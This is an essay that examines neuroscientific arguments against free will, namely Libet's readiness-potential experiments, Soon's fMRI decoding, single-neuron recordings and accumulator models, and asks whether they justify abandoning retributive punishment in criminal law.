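# Neuroscientific Arguments Against Free Will and the Risks of Basing Social Policy on Them

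## Free will, desert and the reasons for punishing

Free will, in the sense used here, is the control people need over their actions to deserve blame or praise for them. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether anyone has it. Since the 1980s, neuroscientists have contributed brain recordings to the debate, and some people in neuroscience, philosophy and law say these recordings show that conscious choice is an illusion. They often argue that criminal punishment should therefore change.

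*Taking Aim at Free Will*, a news feature in *Nature* (Smith, 2011), quotes one of the bluntest denials of free will, from the London neuroscientist Patrick Haggard: "We feel we choose, but we don't." The biologist Richard Dawkins had already applied the idea to criminal punishment. *Let's all stop beating Basil's car* (Dawkins, 2006) argues that retribution is "incompatible with a scientific view of human behaviour". Nobody punishes a broken computer, and audiences laugh when the television hotelier Basil Fawlty thrashes his stalled car with a branch. Dawkins thinks we should likewise see murderers as "faulty units that need fixing or replacing", though he does not explain what replacing a person would involve.

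The neuroscientist David Eagleman proposes a much fuller programme in his 2011 essay *The Brain on Trial*. "Blameworthiness should be removed from the legal argot," he writes. His main worry is the line between the offenders courts excuse and those they blame. A tumour can count in a defendant's favour today because a scanner can show it. Better instruments will reveal causes behind other people's crimes, so the line will move, and Eagleman thinks guilt means little if it depends on the year of the trial. He would have judges ask how likely the offender is to reoffend, what help might change him and which incentives would deter him. Statistical estimates of risk would set the length of confinement, so some offenders would go free sooner and others would stay inside much longer, "even a lifetime". Offenders would get treatment fitted to them, and the state would have to publish the data and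 equations behind the sentences.

Haggard's view of the law is more modest than his quotation suggests. In *Responsibility Between Neuroscience and Criminal Law*, Bonicalzi and Haggard (2019) expect brain science to explain the mechanisms that make responsible action possible and to sharpen the rules about who has an excuse, but not to overturn the idea of responsibility.

### The argument in five steps

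Spelled out, the route from the laboratory to the prison looks like this:

1. Brain activity that a person does not notice comes before the moment at which the person reports having decided.
2. That activity is the decision, and the conscious experience of deciding comes too late to matter.
3. So people lack free will.
4. So nobody deserves punishment.
5. So policy should change: the state should stop punishing people because they deserve it, and should deal with them according to what will prevent harm.

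The first step is an experimental claim that goes back to a 1983 study by Benjamin Libet and colleagues, as Frith and Haggard (2018) recount in *Volition and the Brain*. The second step interprets the experiments and depends on what counts as a decision. The third step is philosophical and the fourth is ethical. The fifth requires facts about courts, prisons and crime forecasts that brain recordings cannot provide.

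Any step in the argument can be wrong even if the others are right. A person might accept the first two and still reject the third, arguing that a decision that begins outside awareness can express the decider's own reasons. In *Mechanical Choices*, the philosopher Christian List (2023) defends free will and responsibility against the neuroscientists but rejects retributive punishment for independent reasons, favouring restorative justice. His position shows that a reader can support much of the reform without relying on any of the neuroscience. It also means that if an early step fails, the later claims are unproved but not necessarily false.

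Dawkins and Eagleman both start at step 3 of the argument, Dawkins from the laws of physics and Eagleman from genes, injuries and upbringings that nobody chose. Following the legal philosopher Michael Moore, List distinguishes two of the challenges to free will. The challenge from determinism is that earlier physical states settle everything we do. The challenge from epiphenomenalism is that conscious choices are by-products of brain events and cause nothing themselves. Libet's experiment bears on the second.

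### Determinism and the positions on free will

Suppose a man of twenty-six walks into a corner shop, shows the owner a knife, takes £400 from the till and runs. He owes money to a drug dealer and has one earlier conviction, for theft. A court convicts him of robbery. Did he act of his own free will?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism as the thesis that, given the way things are at one time, the laws of nature fix everything that happens afterwards. If determinism is true, the state of the world a century before the man's birth settled that he would pick up the knife.

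Compatibilists think the man may still have acted freely. On Moore's version of the view, as List describes it, we should ask whether the man would have acted otherwise if he had chosen to, and whether he would have chosen otherwise if he had wanted to badly enough. The answer to both can be yes in a deterministic world. The second question covers cases like severe addiction, where a craving may be so strong that no amount of wanting would have changed the choice. List replies that both answers can be yes even when the man could not, as things stood, have done anything else, and he doubts that such a limited ability can support real desert.

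Libertarians (unrelated to the political doctrine) hold that people have free will and that free will requires determinism to be false. In their view, the man's choice was open until he made it. Some, such as the philosopher Robert Kane, look for the source of that openness in quantum events in the brain.

Free will sceptics say that nobody has the control over their actions that desert requires. Hard determinists, the older kind of sceptic, based this claim on determinism. Most sceptics now argue that it holds whether or not determinism is true. The philosopher Gregg Caruso sets out their reasoning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018). On this view, if earlier causes determined a robbery, its source lies in things beyond the robber's control. If a chance event made the difference, the robber did not settle the matter either.

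This limits what a brain recording could prove about free will and desert. The philosopher Alfred Mele told Smith that most of his colleagues are comfortable with the idea of rational decisions in a deterministic universe. They would not be surprised to learn that a decision had earlier physical causes. Sceptics who think desert is an illusion would think so even without brain recordings.

### Basic desert and forward-looking responsibility

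Sceptics deny only one of several kinds of responsibility, the kind that involves basic desert, as the philosopher Derk Pereboom defines it. The man is responsible in this sense if he deserves blame just because he committed the robbery while understanding that it was wrong, regardless of any good that blaming him would do.

Caruso and a co-author offer a test for this. An all-knowing judge deals with people after death, when how they are treated can no longer deter, reform or protect anyone. If it would still be right for the judge to treat the robber a little worse than the shopkeeper, only basic desert could justify the difference. Sceptics say it would not be right.

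Forward-looking responsibility survives this. We can ask the man why he did it, tell him that his reasons were bad, and demand an apology and the £400. Pereboom defends such demands because they protect people from further harm, reconcile the man with those he hurt, and improve him morally. In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, Caruso and Pereboom keep these parts of the practice of holding people responsible and drop the backward-looking parts. So the sceptic agrees that the man robbed the shop, that the robbery was wrong, and that others may stop him from doing it again.

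### The four aims, applied to the robber

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001), the authorities who punish someone intend to impose a burden, and they do so to condemn a supposed crime. This distinguishes punishment from taxes, which also take people's money. Anyone who defends punishment faces three questions that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated: why we should have it at all, whom we may punish, and how much.

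Lawyers and philosophers usually give four answers to the question of why.

Retribution is the aim of giving the offender what he deserves. A judge with this aim looks back at the knife, the owner's fear, the money and what the man intended. If the man deserves three years for all this, he should serve three years, even if he has a change of heart on the first night and would never rob again.

Deterrence aims to discourage this man and others from future crimes, so the right sentence depends heavily on other people. During a spate of shop robberies, it might be ten years. If would-be robbers respond mainly to the certainty and speed of punishment, the idea behind one scheme Eagleman recommends, it might be a few weeks, starting tomorrow.

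Incapacitation means making further crimes physically impossible, usually by locking the offender up. For this purpose, the seriousness of a robbery matters only as evidence of what the robber will do next. Depending on his risk of reoffending, he could be released today or might never be released. Eagleman's risk-based sentences mostly serve this aim, although he also wants deterrence and treatment.

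Rehabilitation tries to change the man. He needs treatment for his addiction, and probably help with the debt. He would stay under supervision until the treatment worked, and nobody can predict how long that would take.

Of the four reasons for punishing, only retribution needs desert. The other three require the measure to work. A consequentialist, someone who judges practices by their results, also requires that its benefits outweigh its costs to the robber, his family and taxpayers, and that no gentler method would work equally well. Caruso accepts that sanctions can still serve to incapacitate, rehabilitate and deter if scepticism is true, so step 4 of the argument would remove only retribution. Criminal law already mixes retributive and forward-looking reasons, as Bonicalzi and Haggard point out. The robber might therefore well end up in the same cell after the reform, and the main change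 would be in what decides when he gets out.

### Desert as permission and as limit

Retributivists hold that desert permits the state to make a wrongdoer suffer, whether or not any good comes of it. Dawkins finds this permission barbaric. But desert also limits punishment. Only the guilty may be punished, and no more severely than is proportionate to the seriousness of their offence.

A robber might have a younger brother with the same addiction, the same dealer and the same score on a risk test, who has never robbed anyone. If the state holds the robber because he is dangerous, it has the same reason to hold his brother. A retributivist would object that the brother has done nothing to deserve it. Retributivists can also object to a ten-year sentence meant to deter others. If the robbery deserves three years, the court is imposing seven undeserved years on the robber as a warning to other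 people.

A consequentialist can resist both results by arguing that locking up people who have committed no crime would spread fear and cost a great deal, so the benefits would rarely justify it. This reply is reasonable, but it protects the brother only as long as locking him up would do more harm than good. *Retributive Punishment* points out that a thoroughgoing consequentialist must be ready in principle to justify punishments that many people would condemn as unjust.

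Many theorists want punishment both to reduce crime and to be deserved. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them compromise theorists, and Hart's three questions make room for their view. One might say that we have punishment in order to reduce crime, but that whom we punish and how much depends on desert. Step 4 is a problem for this compromise. If nobody deserves punishment, the robber does not deserve his three years, and we can no longer object that ten years is more than he deserves. Sceptics about free will know this. Pereboom and Caruso propose restraining dangerous offenders much as we quarantine carriers of disease, partly to find another basis for limiting what we may do to them. Sceptics need such a limit, but I think it is an open question whether they can find one.

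One weakness of the limit is that desert has no fixed scale. If legislators decide that robbery deserves fifteen years, then fifteen years is proportionate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Punishment* (2018) traces the "just deserts" doctrine in sentencing to policy analysts who wanted sentences of definite length and thought these fair only if offenders deserved them. Many politicians then lost sight of aims other than retribution and incapacitation. According to Brookings' *Cognitive Neuroscience and the Future of Punishment*, the neuroscientists who want to abolish retribution see it as the root cause of the brutality of American criminal justice.

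### What a court needs before it can convict

Prosecutors in common-law countries generally have to prove both a forbidden act (*actus reus*) and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*), as Bigenwald and Chambon (2019) explain in *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience*. Killing someone intentionally is murder, and the same act without that intention is manslaughter. Our man took the money by threatening the owner, and he meant to.

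English law generally assumes that healthy adults can control their behaviour on rational and moral principles, according to *Volition and control in law and in brain science* (Christensen, Rödiger and colleagues, 2024). Hart called the underlying requirement capacity-responsibility, meaning the ability to understand what the rules require, reason about it, and act on the resulting decision. A man who has this general ability but fails to use it when he commits a robbery is still guilty.

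Courts excuse people who cannot understand or control what they are doing, such as young children and people who act during some epileptic seizures. In 1988 a Canadian jury acquitted Kenneth Parks, who had driven 14 miles to his in-laws' house and killed his mother-in-law, because it concluded that he had been asleep throughout. Under England's 1843 test for insanity, a defendant must show that a disease of the mind kept him from knowing what he was doing or from knowing that it was wrong. A robber who knew both could not use this defence. He could not plead diminished responsibility either, because in England it is a partial defence to murder only.

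At no point in his trial does anyone ask whether brain activity came before his decision. Bigenwald and Chambon conclude that criminal responsibility does not rest on free will at all. On their account it is enough that the man acted on a conscious plan, felt himself to be the author of the act and knew the rules, wherever the plan came from. This takes some force out of Eagleman's worry about the moving line, because a tumour would matter as evidence of a lost ability and not simply as a cause. (Some force, not all: the English defence of diminished responsibility does require a recognised medical condition, so what doctors can diagnose makes a difference.)

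Rigoni, Sammicheli and Sartori (2015), by contrast, write in *Looking for the right intention* that virtually all legal systems assume that people can act of their own free will. Separating the verdict from the sentence resolves part of the disagreement. Bonicalzi and Haggard suggest that free will matters less to whether someone is legally responsible than to why we may punish him. Greene and Cohen (2004) were addressing that second question in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything* when they recommended giving up retribution. A sceptic can grant that the robber acted, intended and understood, and so accept the guilty verdict, but deny that it gives anyone a reason to make him suffer. Replying that the robber felt in control does not answer the sceptic, who objects that this feeling is not enough to justify the punishment.

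## Brain activity recorded before a reported decision

Step 1 of the argument is about whether some brain activity comes before the moment a person reports as the time of their decision. Researchers can time the brain activity fairly well, but they have to rely on what people tell them to time the decision. Much of the dispute over this research is about how far to trust those reports.

### How researchers obtain the readiness potential

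The best-known brain activity of this kind is the readiness potential (RP), a slow build-up of electrical activity before a person moves without an external prompt. Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke first reported it in 1965, under the German name *Bereitschaftspotential*.

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the combined activity of large areas of the brain. The readiness potential (RP) before any one movement is too small to distinguish from the brain's other activity, so researchers ask a volunteer to repeat the movement dozens of times. An electrode on the arm marks when the muscle starts to work each time. The researchers align the recordings to that moment and average them. Fluctuations unrelated to the movement tend to cancel out, leaving a curve. In *Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness*,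 Kong, Barlerin and colleagues (2026) write that the voltage usually starts to drift in the negative direction up to two seconds before the movement, then changes much more steeply over the last half-second.

An average can mislead about the trials that went into it. If the activity jumped suddenly in every trial, but at a different time in each, the average would still be a smooth ramp. The average also includes only stretches of recording that ended in a movement, so it cannot show how often a similar build-up came to nothing. (The accumulator model, which treats the RP as drifting activity that happens to reach a threshold, starts from this problem.)

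### Libet's experiment

By 1983, researchers knew that the readiness potential (RP) could begin a second or more before a movement. Benjamin Libet wanted to know whether people also became aware of wanting to move that early. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) tested six college students and got usable data from five.

The student reclined about two metres from a small round screen. After a tone, he relaxed his muscles and looked at the centre of the screen, and a spot of light began to circle the edge once every 2.56 seconds. The scale around the screen had sixty units, like a clock face, so each unit represented about 43 milliseconds (ms). After the spot had completed one lap, he flicked the fingers or wrist of his right hand whenever he felt like it. The researchers encouraged the students to let the urge come by itself, without planning when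 to act. A few seconds after moving, the student reported where the spot had been when he first became aware of wanting to move. This reported moment is called W time.

A computer averaged the EEG over 40 such movements to produce one RP. Each student came back for six to eight half-day sessions. In some series the students reported when they had actually moved, and in others when they had felt a faint pulse that the researchers delivered to the back of the hand at irregular times. The researchers knew exactly when each pulse had occurred, so they could check the students' reports against it. Libet concluded that the reports ran about 50 ms early, and he corrected W by that amount.

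When the students said that all 40 movements had been spontaneous, the RP began on average 350 ms before W, and never less than about 150 ms before it. When they admitted to some planning, the gap was about 800 ms. Libet and his colleagues concluded that the brain can begin to initiate a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision. (Libet did not think this made the movement inevitable, since he believed people could still veto it.)

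Five students is a small sample, but other laboratories have found the same order of events. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a 2021 meta-analysis by Braun and colleagues that pooled almost 40 experiments of this type. The table gives times in milliseconds relative to the movement.

| Event | Libet, spontaneous movements | Braun and colleagues' average |
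|---|---|---|
| RP begins | −550 | −698 |
| Reported awareness (W time) | −200 (−150 after correction) | −122 |
| Movement begins | 0 | 0 |

The two averages in the last column come from different sets of studies, six for the RP and 33 for W, so subtracting one from the other is not a reliable way to estimate the gap between them. Six studies measured that gap directly, and their average was 479 ms.

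### Predicting left or right from brain scans

Libet's students chose only when to move, so the readiness potential (RP) could reflect general preparation unrelated to what a person chooses. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008) gave people two options and looked for signs in their brain activity of which one they would take.

Volunteers lay in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and watched a stream of letters that changed every half-second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a button with either the left or the right index finger. Afterwards they picked out the letter that had been on the screen when they decided. On average they pressed about 22 seconds into the trial, and they reported making nearly nine out of ten of their decisions within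 the last second before the press.

The researchers then trained a computer program to recognise the patterns of brain activity that went with left and right presses. Two regions, one at the very front of the brain and one in the parietal cortex towards the back, carried information about the coming choice seven seconds before the reported decision. Blood oxygen responds a few seconds after brain activity, so the activity itself may have occurred up to ten seconds before the decision. The program identified the choice correctly about 60% of the time.

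If a person made 100 of these choices, the program would predict about 60 correctly, compared with about 50 for someone guessing. A guesser would get 60 or more right about once in 35 attempts, so one run of 100 would prove little. The case for a real signal rests on consistent results across people. Soon and colleagues also corrected their statistics for the many brain locations and time points they had searched, and checked that the program was not picking up traces of the previous trial.

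A scan that predicts an even choice between left and right with 60% accuracy removes only about 3% of the uncertainty about that choice. The choice contains one bit of uncertainty, and a prediction that is right with probability *p* leaves −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits unresolved, which is about 0.97 when *p* = 0.6.

The figure is also compatible with different accounts of what happened in the volunteers' brains. Perhaps 20 of the 100 choices were completely settled seconds in advance and the scans held no information about the other 80. The program would then get those 20 right and about 40 of the others by luck. Or perhaps every choice began with a slight lean, 60 to 40, towards one side, and none was settled. The program would again get about 60 right. A defender of step 2 can fairly reply that fMRI is imprecise and that a better instrument might have predicted far more.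 A weak prediction does not show whether the choice was still open or already settled.

Soon and colleagues write that the regions encoded the choice "with high accuracy", which overstates a result they plot on a scale running from 50% to 60%. The effect is not limited to finger movements. Later work by the same group, which Triggiani and colleagues describe, found a similar signal about four seconds before people reported deciding whether to add or subtract two numbers.

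### Recordings from single neurons

Far more precise recordings come from electrodes that surgeons sometimes implant in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start. Twelve such patients agreed to do Libet's task on a laptop while the electrodes were in place. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, recorded 1,019 neurons, counting each small cluster they could not separate as one. The patients reported feeling the urge to press the key an average of 193 ms before they pressed it, close to Libet's figure.

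Of the 760 neurons in the middle of the frontal lobe, 128 (17%) changed their rate of firing before the reported urge, some speeding up and others slowing down. Only 8% of those in the temporal lobe did. The earliest and most widespread changes were in the supplementary motor area, a region involved in planning movements.

The researchers next tested whether a program could detect the coming decision in a single trial, without averaging. Using 256 neurons from the supplementary motor area, it did so with more than 80% accuracy. The paper's summary gives the time of this detection as 700 ms before the patients' reported awareness, but the results section gives 500 ms. The safer figure is 500 ms, which Triggiani and colleagues (Kreiman is an author of both papers) also use after allowing for the length of the window in which the program counted the neurons' signals.

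The 80% and 60% accuracies are for different tasks. To reach 80%, the program distinguished the moments just before a reported urge from a baseline period one to two seconds earlier, in trials that all ended with a key press. It did not predict which of two things a patient would do. Three further patients did choose between hands, and their neurons' activity also predicted the choice well above chance. The 256 neurons came from several patients, whose recordings the researchers combined as if they belonged to one brain. In one session where they recorded 37 neurons from a single patient, accuracy 500 ms ahead was 73%.

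Fried and colleagues say they do not know whether the changes in firing cause the feeling of deciding. But they found the early activity in individual neurons and in individual trials, so Libet's finding cannot be dismissed as just an artefact of averaging scalp recordings.

### How well can people time a decision?

All three experiments depend on people reporting when they became aware of deciding. Errors in those reports matter a great deal for Libet's 350 ms gap but hardly at all for Soon's ten-second gap, since nobody thinks people misjudge the time of a decision by that much.

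Psychologists had doubts about the clock long before Libet used it. Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026), in *Decoding time from space*, trace the clock to Wilhelm Wundt, who used a moving pointer in the nineteenth century to study why people misjudge when things happen. Astronomers had met the problem earlier. In 1796 David Kinnebrook lost his job as an assistant at the Greenwich observatory because his timings of stars did not match those of the Astronomer Royal. People tend to remember a moving object as being further along its path than it was, and the size of the error depends on the pointer's speed. Researchers can measure the error for a sound or a key press because they know when it happened, but they don't know the true time of an intention. Libet's correction of 50 ms works only if people misjudge the time of an urge by the same amount as the time of a pulse on the skin, and there is no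 obvious reason why they should.

Asking people to time their decisions may also change the RP. When Kong and colleagues had 25 people watch a clock in virtual reality, the early part of the RP was larger when participants attended to their decision than when they attended to the key press. Triggiani and colleagues cite an experiment by Miller and colleagues in which monitoring a clock enlarged the RP. Triggiani and colleagues think this effect may have made Libet's RP seem to start too early, and that the true gap between its onset and W could be much smaller or even absent.

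Events after a movement can change when people say they decided to move, though they should have no effect on when the decision happened. In a 2009 study by William Banks and Eve Isham, people pressed a button that gave no feeling of a click, and a beep 5 to 60 ms later signalled the press. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided. In a second experiment, people watched their own hand on video delayed by 120 ms, and their reported decision times shifted 44 ms later. Kong and colleagues found that a tone 250 ms after a key press also shifted the reported time of the decision towards the tone.

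In a 2007 study, Hakwan Lau and colleagues applied a magnetic pulse to the brain just in front of the supplementary motor area, either as people moved or 200 ms afterwards. Compared with a sham pulse, people reported having decided 9 ms earlier when the pulse came as they moved and 16 ms earlier when it came 200 ms afterwards. A pulse half a second after the movement did not have this effect.

These studies show that people infer when they decided partly from what happened next, but they do not show how large the resulting error is. Shifts of 9 to 44 ms would leave most of Libet's gap in place, though the experimenters made only small changes and the total bias could be larger. The bias probably pulls the remembered time of the decision towards the movement. If so, people were aware of the decision earlier than they report, and the gap between the RP and awareness is shorter than it looks.

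Fried and colleagues tried to estimate how large the error in the reported times could be by shifting those times in their data and counting how many neurons still changed their firing beforehand. Errors of up to about 200 ms made little difference, while errors of several hundred milliseconds did not fit the recordings. This helps, but the patients always pressed the key soon after the reported urge, so it is hard to tell whether the change in firing was linked to the urge or to the press.

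### Asking people before they move

In 2008 Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett studied the timing of intentions without asking people to read a clock. They played tones at random while people made movements whenever they liked. Anyone who heard a tone while already intending to move had to hold back, and anyone not yet intending to move ignored it. From the missing movements, Matsuhashi and Hallett estimated that people had an intention they could act on about 1.4 seconds before moving, more than a second earlier than W. The RP in the same experiment began earlier still, at about 2.2 seconds.

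The tones may create the intentions they are supposed to detect. *Probing for Intentions* (Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, 2019) compared sessions with and without tones. The tones made people act about 300 ms sooner but did not alter the brain's preparation for the movement.

The newest study of this kind uses a more purposeful task than flicking a wrist. Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, gave 51 people a minute to type as many examples of a category, such as animals, as they could. Occasionally a tone sounded between words, and the researchers asked participants whether they had been about to type their next word and, if so, which word. They used each person's usual pace to estimate when that word would have come. People became more likely than not to say yes 1.1 seconds before the estimated time in the first experiment and 1.3 seconds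 before it in the second. In EEG from 26 of the participants, a signal resembling the RP was stronger during the one second before a tone when they reported an intention to type than when they did not.

Huang and colleagues explain the difference from Libet's results with Matsuhashi and Hallett's model. As preparation for an action grows, it first reaches a level at which people can notice their intention if asked, and only later a level at which they notice it unprompted. The clock method measures the later stage. On this account, people may not become aware of an intention at a single moment.

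The new estimates have their own weaknesses. The interruption kept the word from arriving on time, so the time it would have arrived had to be calculated. The results are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.8 seconds in the first experiment. Having a word in mind may also be different from having an urge to move a finger now. But if the probes are roughly right, people are aware of what they are about to do much earlier than Libet thought, and most of the brain activity in a Libet-style experiment occurs during that awareness.

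Preparation to move and awareness of that preparation do not overlap completely. In a 2013 experiment by Logan Schneider and colleagues, a computer read people's EEG in real time and switched on a light when it predicted a movement. The researchers then asked what the person had been thinking. After about 30% of the predictions, people said they had not been planning to move. Half of those cases could have been false alarms, since the program was wrong about 15% of the time. The rest seem to be cases where people were preparing to move without noticing. The experiment did not require anyone to remember the position of a clock hand.

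### What the recordings establish

The evidence for step 1 is good. Researchers can use brain activity to predict, better than chance, that someone will move or which hand they will use, before the person reports having decided. Doubts about W do little to weaken this evidence, because step 1 refers only to the reported time.

Step 2 needs much more evidence. If the early activity is the decision, the choice should already be made when that activity appears, and none of these experiments shows that. Soon's program was wrong about 40 choices in every 100. Fried's was right far more often, but only in trials where the patient went on to press the key. Soon's team acknowledged this gap in a statement carried by the German science news service idw after the 2008 study, saying "we do not know yet where the final decision is made." The team added that it still had to find out whether a person could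 reverse a decision that these brain areas had prepared.

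## Is the early brain activity a decision?

According to step 2 of the argument, the brain has already chosen by the time the readiness potential (RP) begins, and the person finds out afterwards. This fits the view most researchers held for more than forty years, that the RP was a sign of the brain planning and preparing a particular movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) instead argue in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* that most of the RP is ordinary background fluctuation, and that the decision to move comes only at the end of it, roughly 150 milliseconds (ms) before the button press.

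### A drifting signal and a threshold

People doing Libet's task have no reason to move at one moment rather than another, but they do know that the researchers expect a movement before long. Schurger and colleagues represent this situation with a single signal, *x*, which stands for how close the motor system is to moving. It starts each trial at zero, and a movement follows when it reaches a threshold. In each small step of time Δ*t* it changes by

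Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

Here *I* is a constant push towards moving, which comes from the demands of the task. The leak, *k*, drains the signal faster as the signal rises. In the noise term, ξ is a new random number at every step, as likely to be negative as positive, and *c* sets the size of the noise. With *c* at 0.1, the values that best matched how long volunteers waited before moving were *I* = 0.11, *k* = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298.

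Without noise, the signal would start to rise at 0.11 per second. When it reached 0.1, the leak would be taking away 0.05 per second, so it would rise at only 0.06. Push and leak balance when 0.11 = 0.5*x*, so *x* = 0.22. The signal would reach about 0.20 after five seconds and never go above 0.22, so it would never reach the threshold of 0.298 needed to trigger a movement.

The noise makes the signal wander around 0.22, typically by about 0.1 in either direction (the standard deviation, *c*/√(2*k*)). The threshold is only 0.078 above 0.22, so the signal will cross it sooner or later. If crossing the threshold had no effect, the signal would spend about a fifth of its time above it. The push makes a movement likely within a reasonable time, and the noise determines exactly when it happens.

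Schurger and colleagues reserve the word "decision" for the point when brain activity crosses the threshold for movement. They compare it to tipping the first in a row of dominoes, after which the rest will fall unless someone quickly removes one further down the row.

### How averaging backwards produces a ramp

We can treat the model's trials as researchers treat EEG recordings, lining them up at the crossing and averaging backwards from there.

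At the crossing, every trial is at the threshold of 0.298. An instant before, every trial is slightly below it, because the signal changes in small steps. Half a second before the crossing, the trials are more spread out, but their average is still fairly high, because a signal that was very low then would rarely have reached the threshold in time. Several seconds before, the signal's level does little to predict when it will cross, and the average is nearly flat. The average is therefore a smooth curve that gets steeper towards the movement, even though the signal went up and down in each trial.

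The same thing would happen if we took all of a river's floods and averaged the water level on each day of the fortnight before them. The average would climb smoothly to the top of the bank. This would not mean that each flood was certain a week ahead, since in many other fortnights the water rose and then fell again.

Schurger and colleagues tested this on 14 volunteers who did Libet's task. They kept the values they had obtained from the waiting times and compared the model's averaged curve with the volunteers' average RP from three seconds to 150 ms before the press. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in the RP over that period. They left out the last 150 ms because they think the activity then carries out the movement.

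If the model is right, Libet's gap between decision and awareness largely disappears, because people notice the decision at about the time it happens. The volunteers reported becoming aware of the urge 152 ms before the press on average, about when the signal would cross the threshold. The model could also explain why crayfish show a similar build-up one or two seconds before they start walking, since it requires only a nervous system whose activity fluctuates slowly.

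The model also predicts that the signal should drift towards the threshold and away from it when no movement is coming. To test this, Schurger and colleagues had people repeat the task with a click at an unpredictable moment in each trial. Anyone who heard the click before moving had to press the button as fast as possible. The voltage in the half-second before the click was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. People could not have been preparing for a click they could not predict. The researchers asked them to say "coincidence" if the click came just as they were about to move anyway, and discarded those trials, about 4% of the total. Fast responses were no more common late in a trial than early, so a steady build-up of readiness does not explain the result either.

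The study shows that the RP could arise from fluctuations. Its authors say that it "does not prove" that it does.

### A model in which the decision comes early

The strongest criticism comes from a group that includes John-Dylan Haynes, who also worked on Soon's scanner study. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023) shows that a model with no fluctuations during the trial fits the same results. In this model, the linear ballistic accumulator, the signal's starting level and speed are set at random at the start of each trial, and the signal then rises in a straight line until it hits the threshold. The time of the movement is therefore fixed once the trial begins.

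This model produces a realistic spread of waiting times and, with some scaling, an average curve that looks like the RP. It also predicts the result of the click experiment, because a signal that is already higher when the click comes has less far to rise. So the evidence Schurger and colleagues offered fits a decision at the start of a trial as well as one at the end.

Bogler and colleagues also think that many summaries of the accumulator model exaggerate the role of noise. In 10,000 simulated trials, the constant push contributed 0.7 on average before the signal crossed the threshold, more than twice the threshold, with the leak draining off the excess. The noise contributed nothing on average, and in many trials it held the signal back overall. In 52.7% of the trials the signal crossed the threshold within five seconds, before it had levelled off, rather than reaching a plateau and then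 crossing because of a chance fluctuation. In a version of the model that Schurger published in 2018, the push is 0.1, the leak 0.6 and the threshold 0.1256. Without noise, the signal would settle at 0.167, which is above the threshold. The claim that only a fluctuation can trigger the movement is therefore true of the 2012 values but not of the model in general.

In the model, the noise explains why someone moved after six seconds rather than nine, and the push explains why they moved at all. The push represents the participants' agreement to make a movement, which they knew about. Bogler and colleagues suggest that we could read it as an intention to move that builds up gradually. On that reading, the participants moved mainly because they had chosen to cooperate, and chance determined the timing, which they had been told not to plan.

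Researchers infer the fluctuations from averaged recordings, and nobody has observed them directly. The best place to look for them is inside the brain, and recordings from animals give some reason to doubt that the decision comes late. Masayoshi Murakami and colleagues (2014) recorded from the motor cortex of rats that could either take a small amount of water at once or wait for a signal that brought much more. Sometimes a rat gave up waiting. Some neurons carried information about how long the rat would wait, and Bogler and colleagues point out that most of this information appeared around the start of the trial or before it. In a 2022 study of mice that pulled a lever for water whenever they liked, Catalin Mitelut and colleagues predicted the pulls three to five seconds ahead from activity across the cortex.

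These findings are hard to explain if the timing depends only on noise in the last second or two. But they do not show that the animal had settled on a time, because early activity may make an early or late movement more likely without fixing when it happens. Bogler and colleagues suggest that in the rats it may reflect how soon the animal expected the larger reward. They conclude that the question of an early or late decision is "still not settled", and they say that they are not trying to restore the RP to its old place in the free will debate. Step 2 requires an early decision, so an opponent needs only to show that the data leave the question open, and at present they do.

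### Asking people what they were preparing

If the readiness potential (RP) marks the start of an intention, people should be more likely to say they were about to move when an RP is under way. Some earlier experiments found this. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions: The early readiness potential does not reflect awareness of motor preparation*, suspected that those experiments had mixed trials in which people knew they were preparing to move with trials in which they were already moving and could not stop.

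They recruited 24 students and excluded from the analysis four who showed no visible RP. The students waited about three seconds and then pressed the space bar whenever they felt like it. In about four trials out of ten, a tone sounded before they pressed it, and they had to hold still and say whether they had been preparing to move when they heard it. Pressing the bar within 200 ms of the tone counted as a failure to stop.

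The failures to stop came after a clear readiness potential (RP). In the other trials, the voltage in the quarter-second before the tone was the same whether or not people said they had been preparing. The Bayes factor was 0.091, which means the data were about eleven times as likely if there was no difference. A value below one third counts as evidence against a difference. When the researchers counted the failures to stop as "yes, I was preparing", an RP appeared before the "yes" trials, as in the earlier studies.

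In their typing experiment, by contrast, Huang and colleagues did link a signal like the RP to reported intentions. Thinking of the next word to type may involve a different kind of preparation from waiting for an urge to press a bar.

Gavenas and colleagues then compared models. In their version of the traditional account, an unconscious decision starts the RP, and people who hear a tone after that point say they were preparing. This model predicts a visible difference between "yes" and "no" trials, which they did not find. The linear ballistic accumulator also predicted a difference, and the researchers had to add a delay to make its average curve bend like an RP. Only the accumulator model with a fluctuating signal matched the data, and only when reports depended on whether the signal rose or fell just after the tone. Because the next change in such a signal depends little on its earlier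 changes, the earlier voltage looks the same in both kinds of trial.

This result counts for less than it seems to, for a reason Gavenas and colleagues give themselves. If people base their answers on some other brain signal, every model they tested fits the data. They think this is the likelier explanation. One candidate is a rhythm over the motor cortex called low beta, which was weaker before the tone when people said they had been preparing. (Even that evidence is mixed. The difference was statistically significant, but its Bayes factor was an inconclusive 0.711.)

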